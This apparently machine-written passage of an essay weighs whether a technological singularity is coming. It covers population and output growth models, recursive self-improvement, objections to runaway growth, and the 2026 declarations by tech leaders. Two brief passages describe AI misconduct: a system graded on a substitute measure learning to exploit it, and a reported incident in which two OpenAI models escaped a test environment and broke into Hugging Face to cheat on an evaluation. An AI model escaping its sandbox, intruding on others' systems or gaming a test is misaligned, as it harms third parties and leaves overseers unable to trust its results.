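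The published margins also understate the uncertainty in the date of infinity. Yakovenko had used 2026 in the abstract of a talk, *The Mathematics of Population Growth* (2024). In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) got 2052, give or take 10 years, which doesn't overlap with von Foerster's range. When they fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, they found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a later date can fit the same history if the curve is slightly steeper.

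### From people to output

If economic output had kept accelerating after population growth slowed, the singularity might still appear in output instead of population. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, therefore fitted a similar model to the value of everything the world produces, which rose from about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each.

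In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push each simulated history off course, as plagues and wars did in real history. In the simulations that start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never happens is one in 10⁶⁹. The 2026 version of his paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps 2047 as the median.

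Those odds assume that the model will keep describing the economy. The population formula also had a narrow margin of error, but it covered only errors in fitting the curve, not the chance that the feedback loop behind it would change. Roodman reports signs of such a change. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine out of ten histories simulated from the earlier data, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The straight line he draws toward 2047 puts output at about $130 trillion in 2026. If the economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 2019, actual output is about $90 trillion.

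The long-run fit to world output is not independent of the fit to population. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of world output before then are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a nearly constant income.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, a simulated explosion turned into a crash. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard models, growth tends to speed up when some output funds better technology, and economists got a constant growth rate largely by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model.

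### Machines in place of the missing people

The blogger Scott Alexander used von Foerster's story to explain why the economy stopped accelerating. For most of history, its doubling time had been getting shorter, until around 1960. In his account, the loop broke when families stopped turning extra income into extra children, and the singularity was "cancelled". Machines such as tractors had replaced some of the missing workers, but they couldn't invent anything.

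Roodman's graph exaggerates the break because it counts years back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent points. When a reader counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the points fell nearly on a straight line. But the choice of axis can't explain why growth has been slower and steadier for half a century than his model predicts.

Alexander thinks AI could restore the loop. If money can buy machines that do research, more output pays for more researchers, who raise output further, without the twenty years it takes a person to grow up. He thinks this could work even if the machines were not much smarter than people, because the population loop never depended on people getting smarter.

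The argument requires machines that can do all of a researcher's work, because otherwise the part left to humans would limit the pace. The supply of chips and electricity must also grow with the money spent on them, and the number of machines must grow at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by a colleague of Roodman's, treats models with diminishing returns to research as the most plausible. In these models, even exponential growth requires a growing number of researchers, but growth can still accelerate if output produces more of them.

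Alexander must also assume that people will keep spending the proceeds on more research. Parents in rich countries could have afforded more children than their grandparents had, but they chose to have fewer. The owners of AI systems could likewise spend their profits on something else, although competition gives companies a stronger reason to reinvest than most parents had.

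## Whether machines that improve machines would cause runaway growth

Alexander's machines would restart the population loop just by adding researchers, even if they were no cleverer than people. Good expected more, because he thought each generation of machines would design a cleverer one. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. The result might be an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in ability. This version of the singularity has a proposed cause, unlike a line drawn through a set of milestones, so people can at least argue about whether that cause is strong enough to keep the acceleration going.

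### Good's argument and Chalmers's repair

Good inferred that a machine able to outdo any human at intellectual work could also design better machines. But thousands of people work on an AI system, and a worldwide industry makes the chips it runs on, so a machine might outdo each of them without outdoing all of them together. Good's defenders can reply that software is easy to copy, so a laboratory with one such machine could soon run a hundred thousand copies if it had enough chips.

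The step from better machines to an explosion is weaker. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one that is 5 percent better than itself, the third 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good says, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, published in 2010:

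1. Before long, there will be AI as intelligent as humans.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Each line holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers allowed "before long" to mean centuries and "soon" to mean decades, so his conclusion might come true without anything that looked like an explosion.

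He supports the first premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The best objection is that machines reach human level at different tasks at different times. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in the 1990s, and they may pass them at other work much later. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the argument only requires machines that can do AI research.

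The second premise assumes that people can extend whatever method produced human-level AI, for example with more computing power. A method that learns from human work might instead stall near the human level. Machines have surpassed the people they learned from in games and mathematical proofs, where a program can check the result automatically. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that new model designs and scientific breakthroughs have no such ready-made check, and that a system graded on a substitute measure learns to exploit it. AI research probably falls in between. Researchers can check whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but finding out whether it still works at full size can be very expensive.

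Chalmers supported the third premise with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought that 10 percent more ability would, if anything, lead to a gain of well over 10 percent in the next generation. As evidence, he argued that Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average human, yet this was enough for him to design a computer when the average human would have designed nothing important.

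Thorstad raises three objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. Second, intelligence is not the same as design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without designing a computer. Third, Turing's machines could not design anything themselves, so they are not evidence about a chain of designers. These objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis unsupported but not refuted.

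The clause about defeaters protects the argument from almost any counterexample, so it matters how likely particular defeaters are. According to 虎嗅网, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a mild one to the US Congress on November 30, 2026. He asked for a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, during which the company could not use that model to develop the next. Such a rule would allow at most four to six generations a year. If each generation were twice as able as the last, growth would still be extremely fast, but it would be at most exponential and could not become infinite by a finite date, as hyperbolic growth would.

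### The condition for a runaway

Chalmers's thesis is stronger than runaway growth requires. Whether growth runs away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find compared with how quickly the machines get better at finding them, and one number can express this. Let r be the number of doublings in AI ability that each doubling of total research effort to date produces. Suppose also that effort grows in step with ability, so that machines twice as able do twice as much research in a month.

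Each doubling of ability then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, but the machines doing the research work twice as fast. So it takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r\,-\,1}$$

times as long.

When r is 1, each doubling requires twice as much research as the last and takes just as long, which gives steady exponential growth. When r is 2, each doubling requires only 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. The time per doubling then shrinks fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. When r is 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long.

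In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months, and ability starts at 1.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Ability after three years | When the formula reaches infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4, 2.7 | no value | about 30 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 68 | about 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 11 | about 9 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8 | never |
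| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 4 | never |
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96, 272 | 3.5 | never |

This is Sandberg's growth rule again, with φ equal to 2 − 1/r. In the row for r = 0.5, ability rises by the same amount every month. That isn't runaway growth, but machines would still be eleven times as able after ten years.

A runaway also doesn't have to last long to matter. With r at 2, ability doubles five times in 34 months. If the easy ideas then ran out and r fell below 1, the acceleration would stop, but the machines would already be 32 times as able as they were at the start.

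### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a feedback loop that improves only software, without new chips. AI systems in early 2025 could write code and generate training data but struggled with long or vaguely defined tasks. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if later systems could do all the work, from choosing a research question to testing the finished model. They conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r could be above 1.

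Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The table includes all three values. At 3.6 the formula reaches infinity in two and a half years, while at 0.4 the third doubling alone takes eight years.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for three kinds of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1. The estimates depend on measuring how much research went in and how much the software improved, and the available measures of both are very imperfect.

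Past progress is also hard to interpret because laboratories have added researchers and computing power together for years. If software improved mainly because people could run more and larger experiments, then a million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would achieve much less than the estimates imply. An experiment could separate the effects of researchers and computing power, for example by giving similar teams very different computing budgets, but it would be expensive, and laboratories have little reason to give half their staff too few chips.

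Observing machines improve machines would not settle the question quickly either. Their ability would approach infinity in a finite time if r = 1.2, but not if r = 1. After three years, though, the machines would be 11 times as able with r = 1.2 and 8 times as able with r = 1, and few people would trust a measure of AI ability to tell those apart.

### Thorstad's case against

Thorstad grants that machines may reach something like human intelligence, but he doubts that runaway growth would follow. He thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false.

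He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while the growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent. Research also slows because the literature is too vast for people to keep up with. Machines might be better at that, but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

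That is true, but r already accounts for it, since any finite r means that improvements get harder to find. A runaway depends on how quickly they get harder, and on that point Thorstad's main example is evidence against his conclusion. He reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the industry kept Moore's law going by spending far more. Eighteen-fold is a little over four doublings of effort. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, which is r = 5, far above what a runaway requires.

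One of Thorstad's stronger objections to the idea of runaway growth is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the power of the hardware it runs on. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

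Whether linear progress counts against runaway growth depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The relevant measure for runaway growth is how much research a better machine can do, and nobody has a good way to convert a chess rating or a transistor count into that. Thorstad can reasonably ask advocates for such a conversion. Without one, his linear curves don't show that r is low, nor does the r = 5 from semiconductors show that it is high.

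He also argues that physical limits will slow the machines down. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes them overheat, and a new factory costs billions. Software progress may slow too, if algorithms are already close to the best possible. This last suggestion is hard to believe, because a child learns to talk from a hundred million words or so at most, while developers train language models on trillions, so there must be much better ways of learning. Hardware limits are a more serious problem, though they would cap the growth at some level instead of preventing it.

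Runaway growth is so unusual that predicting it requires very good evidence. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the intelligence explosion widely known, described a model in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. His reasons for expecting fast growth include the possibility that engineers could quickly simplify the first working brain simulation or train a machine on a far larger library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements could come fast but argues that nothing suggests they would continue through repeated tenfold increases. Bostrom himself expected returns on improving simulated brains to diminish.

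That is convincing against Bostrom's 18 months, but much less so against five or six doublings in a few years. Those doublings would not take machines "orders of magnitude" beyond humans in Thorstad's sense, but most people would still call them an explosion. World population grew hyperbolically for centuries, so such growth has a precedent. Thorstad treats population as a warning because its growth later slowed, and both lessons seem fair.

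### The slowest step

The condition on r assumed that research effort grows in step with ability. That assumption fails if machines speed up only some parts of the work.

Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. With nine-tenths of the work going ten times as fast, the job speeds up 5.3 times. With nine-tenths going a thousand times as fast, it speeds up 9.9 times. It never gets to ten. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, whom Thorstad follows here, apply the same reasoning to research and to the economy, where growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

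Suppose machines do nine tenths of AI research, while people and factories still do the other tenth at the old pace. Once the machines are fast enough, making them cleverer barely speeds up research, and the rate of progress levels off at ten times its former level. That would put ten years of AI research into one, but it wouldn't be a singularity in the hyperbolic sense.

In AI research, the most likely slow steps involve computing power. According to 虎嗅网, training a large model takes months and needs electricity and cooling on the scale of a large power station, and adding capacity means waiting years for chips and buildings. A three-month training run has the same effect as Amodei's cooling-off period, because each generation must take at least that long.

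People find ways around bottlenecks. If large experiments are too slow, researchers can learn more from small ones, and clever machines may be good at that. Researchers could also spend three months improving a model they have already trained instead of starting again. So the fraction p is not fixed, and a task that looks essential this year may become avoidable. But runaway growth requires a way around every bottleneck in turn, each found faster than the last. The limit set by the slowest step is therefore the hardest objection for believers in an explosion to answer, particularly when that step is physical, such as building a power station.

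### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin made a related argument about the whole economy in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a blog post written when Kurzweil's book came out. He thought technological progress outside computing had become very slow. He could download shelves of other books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's had taken six weeks to arrive from America, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. Americans were also spending more time driving to shops and work than a generation earlier.

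Quiggin then asked what a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would do. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost. Their contribution to growth would then fade to nothing, and the slow remainder would set the pace. Or digital methods might take over one kind of work after another, as they had taken over photography and music, and each would start improving at the speed of computers. In telecommunications, he wrote, progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990. (His example, from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, works out nearer 50 percent, which doesn't hurt the point.)

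Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price halves ten times, which takes about thirteen years at the pace Kurzweil now reports. Total spending on computing then quadruples if the elasticity is 1.2 and falls to a quarter of its original level if it is 0.8. Only a value very close to 1 keeps computing's share of the economy steady, and Quiggin calls this a knife-edge. In 2005 he put the value a bit above 1, "but not a lot".

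One reason it might stay near 1, he suggested, is that many problems could be like weather forecasting, where each further step of improvement multiplies the computing power needed. Thorstad later drew the same pattern from the survey of chess and oil reservoirs.

Quiggin reissued the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), because he thought a current debate about AI and growth had reached the same point. He posted it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). In the new introduction, he asks whether demand for AI will grow fast enough to pay for the data centers. If superintelligent agents arrive, he writes, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged. Investors would then lose most of their money, and construction would stop abruptly. He finds the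 second outcome slightly more plausible but says no one can be sure.

His argument leaves open the possibility that machines can improve themselves. Coding and mathematics are a large part of AI research, so self-improvement depends on the same fields he expects AI to transform. A laboratory's software could improve explosively even if services such as haircuts took as long as ever. But self-improvement also needs chips, which sales to the rest of the economy must eventually pay for. A low elasticity would therefore leave too little money for chips to sustain it, unless software improved fast enough to do without more hardware.

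### What laboratories have measured

In late 2026, Google had published more specific findings than any other laboratory on whether AI speeds up AI research, and it gave two rather different accounts within two months.

The October safety report for Google's new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was taking over some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

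This was despite the staff's heavy use of AI. 虎嗅网 reports that by September, AI was making 91.3 percent of the code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures of 80 to 90 percent. But only 11.9 percent of the changes that DeepMind merged were fully autonomous, meaning that a human had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote central parts by hand.

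Amdahl's law explains how both findings can be true. If writing code is 30 percent of the work of improving a model (an illustrative figure), making it instantaneous would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research, and that share can't rise much further.

On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. According to the account of the interview in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), AI systems now help researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu credited this with both better models and a faster schedule. He did not claim that the loop runs by itself, and he said humans would continue to oversee it.

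The faster release schedule is weak evidence of runaway growth. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, reports that Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement for DeepMind's improved standing among its competitors, but a laboratory can overtake its rivals without the field as a whole speeding up.

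The two accounts may not conflict. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model while progress stays on its old trend, if the problems have got harder at about the same rate. Semiconductor firms, for example, came to need eighteen times the effort to keep Moore's law steady. Things may also have changed between the work behind the October report and the interview. The October finding deserves more weight because it was a formal assessment of the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a success to a newspaper.

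Amodei has gone further than Kavukcuoglu. According to 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), he wrote in September that AI progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, largely because AI was doing more of the work on its successors. He runs a laboratory and can see things that outsiders can't, but this is still an impression of speed, and such impressions have often been wrong.

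In a 2025 controlled trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The trial used tools from early 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the slowdown it found is probably out of date. Programmers may still misjudge how the tools affect their speed, though. METR's subjects were also maintaining ordinary software, not training models, and a trial of AI research would have to count the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Someone could run such a trial inside an AI laboratory, with current models and a fixed computing budget. The result would be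 better evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development than the percentage of code that AI writes.

Google's October finding is weaker evidence against later runaway growth than it looks. While people still do most of the research, even a large percentage increase in the machines' small contribution hardly changes the total. If AI did the equivalent of 1 percent of the human research effort and that amount doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to match the humans, and for the first four years it would add less than a fifth to the total. During that time, the same numbers would fit a loop with r = 2 and one with r = 0.5 almost equally well.

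## How to tell whether it has begun

People can check a claim that the singularity has begun only if it includes a threshold, a date, and an observation that would count against it. The population forecast for November 2026 had all three, so people could see that it failed. Most statements about the singularity lack at least one. Kurzweil set a date, but the opening chapter of his 2005 book gives only one sign that the event is coming, and it is a joke. In an invented dialogue, he tells a woman named Molly to watch for a million e-mails in her inbox, and she replies that she is almost there.

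### A moment, a period or a point of view

A singularity on a smooth curve has no exact starting date, and on Kurzweil's account only unenhanced people would see a sudden break. In 2045, an enhanced person and an unenhanced neighbor could therefore disagree about whether a break had occurred, and both would be right. If nobody has merged with machines by then, the break should be obvious to everyone, because everyone will be unenhanced.

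Elon Musk describes the singularity as a single moment. In January 2026 he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to LaPresse (2026). Someone falling into a very large black hole feels nothing special at the horizon, and no local measurement reveals it, because its position depends on what happens later. A point of no return in history would be just as hard to detect. People could find out whether they had passed it only by trying to go back, for instance by halting AI development and seeing whether it stayed halted.

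In his 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a slower change in which new abilities keep arriving and soon become routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that on this view the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal. Each new AI ability may then count as another sign that the singularity has arrived, but people could probably have found such signs in any year since 1950.

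### The declarations of 2026

Three technology leaders and the founders of one large company announced during 2026 that the singularity had begun. A fifth announcement came close.

Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity" on January 4 and declared 2026 "the year of the Singularity", as Electrek (2026) reports. By the end of the month he was calling the present "just the very early stages", according to Fortune (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on July 25, that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

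The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors in a letter on August 19 that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Its founders, Patrick and John Collison, had floated the idea in February, according to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026), so they had at most eight weeks of data at the time. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) gives a less modest version of the letter's claim, which omits "we decided" and says that the whole world has entered the singularity.

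Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17. Two days later, he published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) with an introduction that calls the early stages "evident". In May, *AI Radar #27* quoted a more careful view from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that people will look back and realize they were in the foothills.

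| Who | When | Words | What the speaker seems to mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | January 4 | "We have entered the Singularity" | a point of no return, as AI passes human intelligence |
| Hassabis | May | "standing in the foothills of the singularity" | an approach that people will recognize later |
| Altman | July 25 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | a gradual change that has started |
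| Stripe | August 19 | "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" | a sharp upturn in long-run trends |
| Clark | October 19 | "we're in the early stages of the singularity" | science moving too fast for people to keep up |

These statements do not confirm one another. A boom in new companies would satisfy the Collisons even if no machine were smarter than a person, and it would give Clark no evidence about science. Hassabis arguably disagrees with the other four, since being in the foothills implies that the singularity itself has not begun.

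The critics do not share a definition either. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, require a system that improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and they find that neither has happened. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they also doubt that the second condition makes sense, because AI far surpasses people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, looks for loss of control instead. Days before Altman's remark, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson said the models were nonetheless still pursuing a task people had given them, could not sustain themselves, and stopped when OpenAI shut them down. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not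 reached the Singularity*, complains that nobody knows what the word means and traces Musk's declarations back to 2017.

Claims that the singularity is in its "early stages" make it even harder to tell whether it has begun. A speaker in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* says we are in "the beginning slow part," before self-improvement speeds up progress. Slow progress can't refute this claim, because it is what we would expect if the claim were true. In 2005, when the best-known AI product was probably a search engine, Kurzweil wrote, "We are now in the early stages of this transition."

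Most of the speakers also had a commercial interest in what they were saying. Musk's AI company had just closed a $20 billion funding round. The Stripe letter announced the company's largest acquisition, for which it paid more than $8 billion, according to *Scoop* (Primack and Lawler, 2026). Anthropic was weeks from a planned stock market listing when Clark spoke, according to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (财联社, 2026). These interests don't make the speakers wrong, and people who run AI laboratories do see things early, but the five declarations can't be counted as five separate pieces of evidence.

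Their definitions, together with Kurzweil's and Vinge's, suggest four signs outsiders can look for: research too fast to follow, extraordinary economic growth, failing forecasts, and people merging with machines.

### Research too fast to follow

Mathematics is the strongest case. In October 2026 OpenAI put online 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems, some of them famous. Kahn describes some mathematicians who grieved for the loss of human achievement and others who saw plenty left to do, because working through and understanding the proofs would take people months or years.

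This is unusual because hundreds of results, many of them important, arrived at once and no person had ever understood them. A paper written by a person has an author who understands it and can answer questions about it. The number of papers is not unusual, since mathematicians publish over 100,000 a year and 722 is about three days' worth. Nobody has been able to read the whole literature for a very long time.

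Checking a result is different from understanding it. In July, a counterexample found with AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about equations that dates from 1939. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. So a machine can find something that people have missed for decades but can easily follow. With a long proof, though, a computer may be able to confirm every line while nobody can explain why the theorem is true.

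A fair version of the test would measure the backlog of results known to be correct but not understood by any person. If the backlog grows every year, people are falling behind. The October papers created a backlog, but a single batch can't show growth. If mathematicians understand those results by 2028 and no larger backlog has replaced them, the claim will have failed in mathematics, the field that suits it best.

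Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because it needs no laboratory, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond. According to 财联社, Clark put most of the acceleration in the future, telling his audience to expect faster progress across science over the next few years. His predictions in May were more specific, and a summary on daily.dev lists them as a Nobel-winning discovery by AI by 2027 and recursive self-improvement by 2028. These predictions have dates, but Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery, so checking the first on time would require someone to judge whether a discovery deserves the prize before it gets one.

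### Economic growth far above past rates

Anthropic's economists have published scenarios for the United States in 2030 that later data could contradict. The figures, in 2025 prices, appear in 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026). The last column below shows the average growth each scenario implies from 2025.

| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Compared with no AI effect | Average growth per year |
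| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra effect from AI | $33.5 trillion | – | 2% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher | 2.3% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% higher | 3.6% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% higher | 7.9% |

Only the extreme scenario assumes a singularity, in which AI takes over complex research and improves itself. In that scenario, the economy would be growing 15.4 percent a year by about 2030, fast enough to double in under five years. The United States grew that fast from 1941 to 1943, when war orders put idle workers and factories to use, but no large rich country has done so in peacetime.

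Nothing in the official figures for 2026 resembles this. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, an ordinary level, and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, HRD America reported in December. In August, AI's effect on national productivity and employment still barely showed.

Ordinary growth in 2026 does not count against the extreme scenario, because most of its acceleration comes later. Suppose growth rises in equal steps from 2 percent in 2026 to 15.4 percent in 2030. That produces an economy of about $46 trillion, close to Anthropic's figure, and requires growth of roughly 5 percent in 2027 and 9 percent in 2028. If growth in 2028 is only 3 percent, the scenario is almost certainly wrong. The modest scenario will be much harder to judge, because it adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth and statisticians often revise their first estimates by more than that.

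Stripe sees faster change in its own data. Its net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41 percent higher than a year earlier. The company told Kahn that new sign-ups rose 50 percent and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Incorporations through Atlas, a Stripe service that sets up companies in Delaware, more than doubled.

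This is evidence of a change among Stripe's customers, who are not a representative sample of the economy. Stripe acknowledges "selection effects" in the letter, since innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, and 88 percent of the leading AI startups on a *Forbes* list build on it. The company was also growing very fast before the date it chose, with payments through its platform rising 34 percent in 2025, according to Primack and Lawler. Revenue and payment volume are different measures, but growth of 34 percent followed by 41 percent looks more like a very good year than a historical break.

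The Atlas figure is also less significant in context. Atlas now handles a little over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations. If its number doubled while everyone else's stayed the same, total incorporations rose by about 14 percent, and by less if some founders switched to Atlas from a lawyer.

Business formation is also changing outside Stripe. A Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census Bureau data, which Kahn cites, found 20 percent growth in one-person firms since 2025 and almost none in the formation of larger ones. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to need employees. That is plausible, but a new firm does not necessarily add output, and some people who start one-person firms used to do the same work as employees.

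The Collisons ask their investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times today's. The economy would reach that size in 78 years at 3 percent annual growth, or in 16 years at 15.4 percent.

An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could be under way for years without showing up in national accounts. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies must redesign their work, and governments must acquire expertise, before rapid progress inside laboratories changes daily life. Slow growth is good evidence against Clark's extreme scenario and the Collisons' idea of an economic phase change, but much weaker evidence against Good's intelligence explosion.

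### Losing the ability to predict

Vinge's singularity is the point where forecasts stop working, and forecasts about AI have been unstable. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes another reversal. Its host recorded a video explaining why experts had started to expect human-level AI later than before, but they were changing their minds again by the time he published it.

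Stripe likewise writes that many predictions by wise people have already proved false, but that is true of almost any period. To show that prediction is breaking down, someone would need to compare the errors of good forecasters now with their errors ten years ago, on questions of similar difficulty that look equally far ahead. A string of surprises about AI isn't enough, particularly when forecasts of population or the tides are as good as ever.

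Clark's lecture counts against Vinge's version of the singularity. Clark announced the singularity and then presented estimates of American output in 2030 to the nearest hundred billion dollars, which should have been impossible under Vinge's definition. The spread of the scenarios is more informative than any one of them, though. The highest is 30 percent above the lowest only four years ahead, while ordinary forecasts for a rich country usually differ by a few percent over such a period. If serious economists come to accept a range that wide, it would be a real loss of foresight, which anyone could measure.

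### People merging with machines

Only Kurzweil's version of the singularity requires humans to merge with machines, and that clearly hasn't happened. He wrote in 2005 that after the singularity there would be no distinction between human and machine, and that billions of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would extend human intelligence. In 2026, a small number of patients have brain implants, and the best known let paralyzed people control a computer by carrying instructions out of the brain, without adding to their intelligence.

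According to Kahn, Musk and Altman have both said that humans will eventually need to merge with computers, as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Yet both also say that the singularity is already here. So either they have dropped Kurzweil's definition or they expect its central part, the merger, to come later.

### How earlier dated forecasts have done

In a 1909 essay, the American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest forecasts of when thought would reach its limit. He divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years would follow, then a last phase of about 4, ending in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and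 about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

People who cite Adams as a prophet tend to quote the second date and leave out the first. The rule's result also depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or 5 years. Nobody can say what it would look like for thought to reach its limit, so nothing that happened in 1921 or 2025 could have proved him wrong.

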